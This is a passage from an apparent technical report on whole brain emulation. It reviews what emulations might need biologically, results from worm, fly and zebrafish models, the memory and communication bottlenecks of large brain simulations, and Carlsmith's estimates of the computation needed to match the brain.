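Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how other neurons respond to their inputs. Many are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. In 2008, researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and were still finding more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably need all of them, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness and can switch a network from one pattern of firing to another.

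Direct evidence that chemicals acting outside synapses are important comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head, recorded the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram because of these chemicals. Many of the fast connections depended on the type of vesicle (a small membrane packet) that releases neuropeptides.

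Some chemicals spread well beyond the cell that releases them. Nitric oxide can pass through cell membranes and travel 100 to 200 micrometres. Simulations suggest that dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. A connectome doesn't show these paths, so a model that includes them also needs a map of the space between cells and a way to calculate diffusion through it.

Gap junctions are physical connections, but brain maps often miss them. In a 2024 worm model by Zhao and colleagues, deleting synapses or gap junctions disrupted activity across the whole network and made the simulated worm worse at moving forward. A real worm might compensate for these losses in ways that the model cannot.

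Glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through glial networks. Glia may process information, or they may mainly regulate the local supply of energy and oxygen. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling glia in as much detail as neurons would increase memory needs at least tenfold. The extra computation could be small, because calcium in glia changes over seconds. If glia had ten times as many variables as neurons but needed only ten updates a second, compared with 10,000 for neurons, they would add about 1% to the computation.

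Sandberg and Bostrom also gave informal estimates of how likely an emulation is to need various other features, and how hard each would be to add:

| Feature | Likely to be needed? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered transmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
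| Chemicals diffusing between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and rewiring | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Electric fields between neighbouring cells | Possible | Medium |
| Exact activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |

"Minor" here refers to the work of adding a feature to a model once researchers have the data. For neuromodulators, getting the data is the hard part. In larval zebrafish, for example, researchers have identified more than 100 neuropeptides, but developing sensors that can track them in a living brain is still difficult.

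There is unusually good evidence that an emulation does not need to reproduce the brain's exact activity at the moment of scanning. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, so all but the most recent memories must be stored in something more durable than ongoing electrical activity. An emulation started from a scan of the brain's structure might lose those recent memories.

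### Learning and the chemistry inside cells

An emulated person whose synapses never changed could not form new long-term memories. Some models of this change, called plasticity, track only a synapse's current strength, while others track more than 30 interacting substances. About 200 chemical species take part in plasticity, but Sandberg and Bostrom cite work suggesting that many of them redundantly do a few basic jobs, such as triggering a change and maintaining it. They expect a handful of variables per synapse to reproduce most observed plasticity, but they leave open whether an emulation needs the full chain of reactions.

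The level of detail matters most for memory. With 10^15 synapses, each byte per synapse takes a petabyte, so storing 30 variables per synapse as four-byte numbers would take 120 petabytes.

The longer a model has to run, the more kinds of plasticity it needs to include. The small spines that receive many synapses can change within hours or days, while dendrites grow and retract over months. New neurons take more than a week to develop, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation running for only a few days could probably ignore them. Lasting memories require changes in gene expression, but no one knows whether a model would have to simulate the genes involved.

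Some researchers think the chemistry inside neurons does much more than support electrical signalling. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) for the view that brain models need to take chemistry more seriously. Reactions inside a cell can process information on timescales from less than a millisecond to weeks. Cells also change how proteins behave by attaching phosphate groups to them. A protein with ten independent attachment sites has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. If many of these states mattered, a model might have to store the state of individual molecules.

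Noise limits how much information a synapse could store in this way. A small spine has a volume of about a tenth of a femtolitre, so it contains only about 60 molecules of a substance at a concentration of one micromolar. That number would typically vary randomly by about 13%. Chemical switches that are stable in larger volumes become unreliable below about a femtolitre.

But with so few molecules, a smooth concentration is also a poor description. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that synapses stay reliable because many of their proteins are bound together or anchored to membranes. A model might then need to capture only the statistical behaviour of these protein complexes, which would take far less computing power than tracking each one.

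### Microtubules and quantum effects

Tuszynski's figure of 10^28 operations a second assumes that microtubules compute classically. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum effects also play an important role in the brain. A quantum computer relies on superpositions, which are combinations of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence.

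Sandberg and Bostrom cite the physicist Max Tegmark (2000), who calculated that superpositions in microtubules, and in the ions that produce spikes, would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. A spike lasts about 10^-3 seconds, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and others replied that cells might be able to protect superpositions. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond those of ordinary chemistry, and nothing in the brain's behaviour that seems to require such effects.

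If the quantum theories were right, a conventional computer could not emulate the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of microtubules in the brain at 10^16. If each stored one quantum bit, a conventional computer would have to keep track of 2^(10^16) numbers. Their inputs give only about 4 × 10^11 microtubules, but a conventional computer could not emulate that many linked quantum bits either.

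Decoherence is no argument against classical computation in microtubules. Sandberg and Bostrom object to that idea because neurons use a lot of energy, and if each one already contained so much computing power, it would be hard to explain why the brain needs so many.

### The worm

Researchers can test these arguments on small animals, because they can measure much of the nervous system and need little computing power to simulate it. In 1986, White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. An ordinary home computer can run a model of this nervous system. But when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, nobody had a validated emulation of the worm.

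A wiring diagram does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the worm C. elegans, researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011 to simulate the worm, had to fill gaps with data on similar ion channels from other species. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to communicate through graded changes in voltage instead of spikes, so standard spiking models do not fit them.

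Recordings of the whole nervous system would help, but the worm's body bends and stretches as it moves, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. No large dataset covers 90% of a worm's neurons. One of the larger projects recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, 1.7 times a second, in 16-minute sessions. Combining data from different worms is also difficult, because as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 diagram was a composite of several animals.

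OpenWorm can reproduce basic crawling, but signals in the model travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm gets no feedback from its own movement. BAAIWorm, a model by Zhao and colleagues, includes this feedback. It simulates 136 neurons, each with many compartments, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical in a virtual environment as a real worm does.

The researchers checked their neuron models against recordings from five representative cells, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. A good match does not prove that the synapses are right, because different synapse settings can produce similar activity. Neither model includes neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that does.

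Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on recordings of 284 worms to predict the animals' activity without modelling their biology. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting nine times as far ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

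### The fruit fly

Work on the fruit fly has produced better evidence that simple models can be useful. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled more than 127,400 neurons, about nine-tenths of the fly's brain, as simple integrate-and-fire units. They based the model on the fly's connectome and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, a scaling factor for the strength of all the synapses, by matching how strongly a feeding neuron responds to sugar.

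Philip Shiu and colleagues activated or silenced neurons in their model of a fly brain and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 tests, most of which involved feeding or cleaning the antennae. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Shiu co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, so its favourable account of this work is not independent.

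For these short reactions to a stimulus, wiring and the signs of the connections may matter more than the details of each cell. The model leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. In a silent network, inhibiting a neuron may have no visible effect because there is no activity to suppress. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with normal background activity. The tests also compare the model with flies in general, not with the fly whose brain provided the connectome, so they cannot show whether the model captured anything specific to that fly.

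Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They held the wiring fixed and trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model's neurons then responded to light, darkness and direction much as the real ones do. The results were much worse when the researchers changed the wiring or swapped excitation for inhibition.

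A film of a lifelike simulated fly is much weaker evidence of brain emulation. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, but they controlled it with an artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies. The movements show that the model of the body is good, but they are little evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

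### Zebrafish and the problem of measuring fidelity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a public benchmark released in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to different visual scenes. The task is to predict later activity from earlier activity. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the three-dimensional video of the brain without first picking out individual neurons.

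Their network predicted activity better than neuron-by-neuron methods when given a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In a type of scene absent from its training, it predicted the next frame better than later ones. Training it on two other fish first did not help. The network is not an emulation, because it uses no wiring diagram and does not model how visual input affects the fish's brain.

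ZAPBench also has limits as a test of emulations. It records activity about once a second, too slowly to test whether a model gets the timing of spikes right, because the fastest neurons in the fish are roughly a hundred times faster. It also compares each prediction with a single recording. A fish's brain activity would differ somewhat if it saw the same scene twice, so even a perfect model would differ from the recording. To apply the noise-floor criterion, researchers would need repeated recordings to measure this natural variation.

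Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether wiring alone could predict activity in a small part of the fish's brain. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in a circuit that controls eye position and built a very simple model that ignores individual spikes. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Even the populations-of-neurons level was detailed enough for that question in that circuit.

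Zanichelli and colleagues want future benchmarks to test behaviour in a simulated body and responses to deliberate interference, such as silencing a neuron. A model that predicts normal activity for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail under such interference. They scored existing models of several species on ten features, and no model did well on all ten.

### What experts expected and what is still unknown

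The 2007 workshop's preference for the levels from the spiking network to the metabolome came from a poll of participants. Two of them thought coarser models might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, though later ones could be simpler once researchers had learned what to leave out.

John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the workshop, thought that an emulation would need at least a spiking network to capture what is distinctive about one person's brain. He expected that it would probably need the metabolome level or something more detailed to capture everything that ion channels and internal chemistry contribute. Others thought that even capturing what is distinctive about a person would require the electrophysiology level. The poll was small and informal, and nobody had yet mapped the whole brain of an adult fly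 or tested a model of one.

In the 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a faithful emulation needs only neurons and their connections or also individual molecules and their shapes, and how much of the body it must include. They are also uncertain how much glia, neuropeptides, hormones, gap junctions and the rules of plasticity matter. To find out which details matter, they propose measuring as much as possible in the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish, ideally collecting all the data from the same individuals. They think the worm may be the only animal in which researchers can currently test models at the finest levels of detail.

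## What large brain simulations have needed in practice

When researchers have run large brain models, storing the synapses and passing spikes between chips have usually been harder than doing the arithmetic, which is the main requirement assumed in a FLOP/s estimate. The simulations have also run much more slowly than a living brain.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Times slower than real time | What the researchers checked |
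|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K computer, 82,944 processors | about 2,400 | Capacity of the software and machine |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K computer, 82,944 processors | 578 | Resting firing rates, one eye reflex |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Brain-scan signals, ratings of pictures |
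| Mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku | about 32 | Technical feasibility |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Integrate-and-fire | 32 GPUs | about 15 | Spike statistics against earlier software |

### From the K computer to the whole human brain

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operated the K computer, said the 2013 run was a test of the software and the machine. The neurons had random connections, and one second of activity took about 40 minutes to simulate.

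Yamazaki and colleagues used the same number of K's processors for their 2021 model of the cerebellum. The model had about 40 times as many neurons as the random network but only half as many synapses, and it ran four times as fast. It had nearly four-fifths as many neurons as a human brain but at most about 5% as many synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the researchers compared the model's resting firing rates with experimental data and tested a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. During the reflex, the model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in animals.

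In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University published the first run in the table with as many neurons as a human brain. They used 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), each with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model averaged about 560 synapses per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human brain has five to ten times as many. He adds that the run covered about five minutes of biological time, which would take ten hours at 120 times slower than real time.

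The model's wiring came from brain scans of one of the researchers. Structural scans gave the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres wide, and a second type of scan gave the probability of a connection between any two cubes. A human brain contains roughly 40,000 to 50,000 such cubes, so each holds about two million neurons. The scans therefore provided information about connections between regions, but not between individual neurons.

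Lu and colleagues tuned the model to functional MRI scans made during a picture-viewing task. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The simulated signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input, though some of this agreement is a result of the tuning. Functional MRI also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and changes slowly, so a good match is only weak evidence that individual neurons fire at the right times. The researchers also trained the model to predict people's emotional ratings of pictures, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the actual ratings.

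### The mouse cortex and the plans for JUPITER

The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons but models each one in much more detail. The announcement from the Allen Institute in Seattle describes a whole mouse cortex with 86 interconnected regions (Dueweke, 2025). According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the simulation models each neuron as a branching tree of compartments, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku needed about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. GeekWire reported that Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run a "technical milestone".

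Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex, so the researchers had to build the wiring from two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense synapse-level map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons.

The Fugaku run gives a rough practical check on the paper estimates for compartment models. GeekWire puts the machine's speed at more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second. If the run used the whole machine, then running 32 times faster on the same software would take about

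32 × 4 × 10^17 = 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s

of nominal capacity, or 1.3 × 10^12 for each of ten million neurons. At Izhikevich's price for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a neuron with 10,000 compartments should need only 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The machine therefore had about 100 times as much nominal capacity per neuron as the paper estimate would require. Part of the gap may come from more complicated ion channels than Izhikevich counted, and part from processors waiting for data. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 10^23 FLOP/s for a human brain, compared with 10^21 to 10^22 on paper.

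Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, calculate that their software could handle a human-scale network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer (one that can perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s) at Jülich in Germany. The largest network in the paper had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Futurism reported that the team had already demonstrated that the human-scale network could run on JUPITER, but the paper contains only a projection.

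Golosio and colleagues ran four copies of the program on one node of Leonardo to estimate how larger networks would fit in memory. Each copy built its share of a much larger network as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. These trials tested memory use and construction time but simulated no activity, so they did not show how fast the full network would run. The projected network would have fewer synapses than the 164 trillion estimated for the human neocortex.

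### Why the number of neurons is not enough

The randomly connected network simulated in 2013 had about 25 times as many neurons as a whole mouse brain, but it did not reproduce any particular brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a model must meet minimum conditions to count as an emulation. The model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, take their connections from an accurate synapse-level map, include different types of cell, represent each neuron with at least one compartment, and simulate activity at the timescale of spikes.

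None of the mammalian models in the table meets the wiring condition. The fruit fly model described earlier comes closer, because its connections come from a real fly's brain.

### The 2025 survey's two scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what a real-time emulation would need under two sets of assumptions. The simpler scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and each arriving spike produces a current that rises and then fades along a fixed curve. The more detailed scenario uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses with short-term plasticity.

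| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Result for time-driven simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 6,200 | Fits on one modern GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | Fits on one modern GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 2 × 10^11 | 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^19 FLOP/s, 1 to 3 petabytes |

The mouse synapse count in the table is the survey's density, 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, multiplied by a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Dividing the mouse totals by this count gives about two to five operations per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, and 5 to 9 bytes per synapse, enough to store one or two 32-bit numbers. With the same requirements per synapse, 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough for a human brain with 2 to 4 × 10^14 synapses. A brain with 10^15 synapses would need several times as much computing power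 and memory.

In these estimates, memory determines how many chips are needed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating a mouse brain would take 5 to 10 H100s for the arithmetic, but 13 to 25 to hold its synapses in memory. A human brain would take 10,000 for the arithmetic and 12,500 to 37,500 for memory. Schons, who led the survey, gives similar numbers for the simplest neuron models, at about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

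In another of his summaries, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons gives 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron with its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that suggests a requirement of about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the survey's figure.

Neither scenario includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that an emulation built this way therefore could not form new memories. They also say the detailed scenario is not an upper limit, because a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. The estimates count only the operations in the equations, not the time processors spend waiting for memory or for each other.

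### How much memory the synapses take

In the Leonardo runs, each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses. That leaves at most

64 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 2.53 × 10^9 synapses ≈ 25 bytes per synapse,

which also has to cover the neurons, the tables for routing spikes and the temporary space needed to build the network. Golosio and colleagues also fitted the macaque model onto eight of these GPUs, which works out at about 21 bytes per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes for a synapse in their spiking network. At these two prices, the synapses of a human brain would need:

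| Bytes per synapse | Memory for 10^14 synapses | GPUs with 64 GB | Memory for 10^15 synapses | GPUs with 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 petabytes | 12,500 | 8 petabytes | 125,000 |
| 25 | 2.5 petabytes | 39,000 | 25 petabytes | 390,000 |

At 25 bytes per synapse, one such GPU holds less than 0.003% of the smaller total.

A program can avoid using this much memory by not storing the connections. According to NVIDIA, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny at the University of Sussex ran a macaque visual cortex model with 24.2 billion synapses on one desktop GPU. At eight bytes each, the synapses would have filled 194 gigabytes, far more than the card could hold. Instead, whenever a neuron fired, the program recreated its connections and their strengths from the rule that had generated them.

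Lu and colleagues had about 2.2 × 10^14 bytes of GPU memory for 47.8 trillion synapses, or less than five bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues say that the Digital Brain, a Chinese-built simulator that is apparently the one Lu and colleagues used, does not store information about individual synapses.

This method works when a short rule and a random number generator can reproduce the wiring. It would not work for an emulation of a particular person, because its connections would come from a scan and no such rule could reproduce them. An emulation that learns also has to store every change to its synapses.

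The software that Golosio and colleagues built for Leonardo stores each synapse but also relies on generated wiring. When two GPUs need matching tables of connections, both produce the same random numbers from the same starting value, so they do not have to exchange the tables. The researchers list efficient loading of a complete connectome from a file as future work.

### Why the processors wait

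Once a network fits in memory, the simulation's speed depends on how quickly the program can find and move the data. When a neuron fires, the program looks up that neuron's targets, reads the strength of each connection, adds the signal to each target's input and writes the result back. Each time a neuron with 10,000 synapses fires, the program must make 10,000 of these updates, often at scattered places in memory.

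Each synapse update involves little arithmetic. An update that reads eight bytes and does ten operations performs about one operation per byte. An H100 reads roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it would need to do about 300 operations per byte to reach its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. At one operation per byte, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Much of the chip's peak speed also comes from circuits designed to multiply large matrices, and scattered synapse updates cannot easily use those circuits.

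Most neurons in a large model also have targets on other chips. In the software for Leonardo, each GPU stores the connections that lead to its own neurons, along with a stand-in for each outside neuron that makes any of those connections. When an outside neuron fires, its GPU sends a short number that identifies the stand-in, and the receiving GPU delivers the spike along all of that neuron's connections there. A spike therefore crosses the network once for each receiving GPU instead of once for each synapse.

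Traffic between the GPUs is still heavy. Neurons in the Leonardo network have 11,250 outgoing connections on average, or about 11 to each of the 1,024 GPUs, so nearly every spike has to reach nearly every GPU. At about eight spikes per neuron per second, the network produces 1.8 billion spikes for each second of simulated time.

The GPUs must also stay synchronized, because a neuron's next state depends on spikes from other neurons. At each exchange of spikes, the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest. If they exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, a real-time simulation needs 10,000 exchanges a second, and each has to finish in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Exchanges can be less frequent when signals between chips have longer simulated delays, since a spike that takes a millisecond to arrive doesn't have to be sent immediately.

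Adding GPUs provides more memory and computing power, but it also spreads each neuron's targets over more chips. Real brains may be easier to divide among GPUs than random networks, because many connections reach only a few hundred micrometres and only some neurons project to distant areas. Golosio and colleagues suggest keeping neighbouring neurons on the same or nearby GPUs, sending local spikes directly between pairs of GPUs and using group-wide exchanges only for long-range connections. Users of their software currently have to assign neurons to GPUs themselves.

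The 2024 human-scale run shows how little arithmetic a GPU may do under these conditions. If the slowest speed belongs to the highest firing rate the researchers tried, 30 spikes a second, each GPU delivered about

47.8 × 10^12 × 30 ÷ (118.8 × 14,012) = 8.6 × 10^8

spikes to synapses every second. At ten operations per delivery, that is under 10^10 FLOP/s, and updating the neurons might add a similar amount. GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory can typically do around 10^13. Schons blames the slow speed of the run on the connections between GPUs.

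The model ran 65 times slower than real time at its fastest. If that was at the lowest firing rate, seven spikes a second, then the running time less than doubled when the number of spikes more than quadrupled. Much of the time must have gone to work that does not depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and synchronizing the GPUs.

Communication matters most for simple neurons. A neuron modeled with many compartments needs more calculation between spikes, so the processors have more to do while they wait. But a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, found that memory bandwidth and delays between chips were important limits for every type of neuron model studied, and were most severe in large networks whose neurons had many inputs.

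### Slower progress in memory and communication

Over roughly the past two decades, peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for computing speed, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links. Engineers call the growing gap between the speed of calculation and the speed of data access the memory wall.

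Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. In 2004, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has about 5.4 petabytes. It is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. The Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte of memory for each FLOP/s, while El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes.

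El Capitan's memory could hold 10^14 synapses at 25 bytes each, but not 10^15 synapses at eight bytes. A forecast based only on the falling price of FLOP/s would therefore be too optimistic about when a machine could run a large spiking network in real time.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips avoid some of this data movement by placing memory beside the circuits that update the neurons. These circuits work mostly when a spike arrives. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has room for more than 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

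About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain. But Hala Point has only about 111 synapses per neuron, so matching the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 Hala Points. These figures are based on the hardware's capacity, not on a brain model run on it.

Neuromorphic hardware depends on the event-driven updating described earlier, so it suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons poorly and helps less when neurons fire often. If each of a neuron's 10,000 synapses delivers ten spikes a second, a program that updates the whole neuron at each input makes 100,000 updates a second, compared with 10,000 for a program that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

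Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only at spikes would cut the total computing requirement by several orders of magnitude, even if five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still ran on a fixed clock. That saving looks too large for a human brain if the starting point is their rounded figure of 10^19 FLOP/s. With Izhikevich's operation count for each compartment, the neurons alone would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which limits the saving to a factor of about 20. If each compartment took only 300 operations per millisecond, near the bottom of the survey's range, the limit would be just under 80.

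The runs on Leonardo already delivered spikes to synapses only when neurons fired, so adopting the method would not make them faster. The method does not reduce storage either, because an inactive synapse takes up as much memory as an active one.

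## Estimates of the computation sufficient to match the brain's abilities

Matching what people can do may take far less computation than emulating a brain, because designers can use any method that works.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain's ability to perform tasks. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to predict when AI would be able to do the tasks that people do. He defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs, which excludes consciousness and personal identity. His examples include reading a description of a software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and earning full marks within six hours on new problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics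 competition.

Carlsmith tries four methods to find a computing rate that would be enough to do what the brain does. He does not claim to find the smallest such rate, or one that is uniquely equivalent to a brain. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

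### Counting spikes

The method that Carlsmith trusts most counts events in the brain, as the estimates for spiking networks do, but it asks less of the model. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else in the cell. His total therefore has three terms:

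total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + other kinds of signal.

Ordinary signalling includes the effect of each spike on the synapses it reaches. The cost depends heavily on how often neurons fire, and energy use limits that. In 2003, Lennie calculated from the energy cost of spikes that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. He got only 0.94 with assumptions that all understate the cost, and an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings often suggest higher rates, but they may favour active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second:

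10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes/s = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events/s.

In the simplest model, each event adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, since most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or less. His high estimate is 100 FLOP per event, which is enough to cover a 2010 estimate by Sarpeshkar that counted 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses.

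The model must also calculate when each neuron fires, which can take as much computation as simulating the synapses if done at every time step.

| Model of the firing decision | FLOP per step | Step length (ms) | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 | 10^17 |
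| Deep network trained to copy one cortical neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 | 2 × 10^21 |

The last row is the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. The earlier minimum of 2 × 10^5 operations per millisecond left out the network's first layer and treated each filter as one time step wide. Carlsmith allows for 35 steps, and the study's lead author told him that the resulting count looked about right. But Carlsmith gives the count little weight, because it came from a single study and a smaller network might do the same task. He thinks even the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the task requires, so he uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 for firing decisions too. He calls computation in dendrites the largest uncertainty in that range.

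Nobody knows how the brain learns, so estimates of the computation needed for learning rely on examples of possible methods. Under Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it, an update takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, works out how each connection should change to reduce the error. It takes about twice as much computation as running a network that doesn't learn. The brain's energy use also suggests that learning needs only a modest amount of computation. By Lennie's estimates, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event would probably cover learning. If every synapse needed an update each millisecond instead, each FLOP in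 the update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s to the total.

He expects the remaining signals to add little to the computation needed, even though they can matter a great deal to behaviour, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide.

The overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding the three upper figures for synapses, firing and learning would give 3 × 10^17, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. The method may also overcount, because neurons often duplicate one another's work. An outsider who counted events in a computer chip this way would also overestimate what the chip can do.

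The experts who spoke to Carlsmith disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Some start with simple models and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full biology and want evidence that a model can leave any of it out. Neither side can easily settle this with current methods. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The techniques found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

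### Scaling up from part of the brain

Another method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation the computer needs to the whole brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which would take a computer about 10^9 calculations a second. He multiplied this by about 10^5 to get 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

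The right factor for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is unclear. Carlsmith's summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

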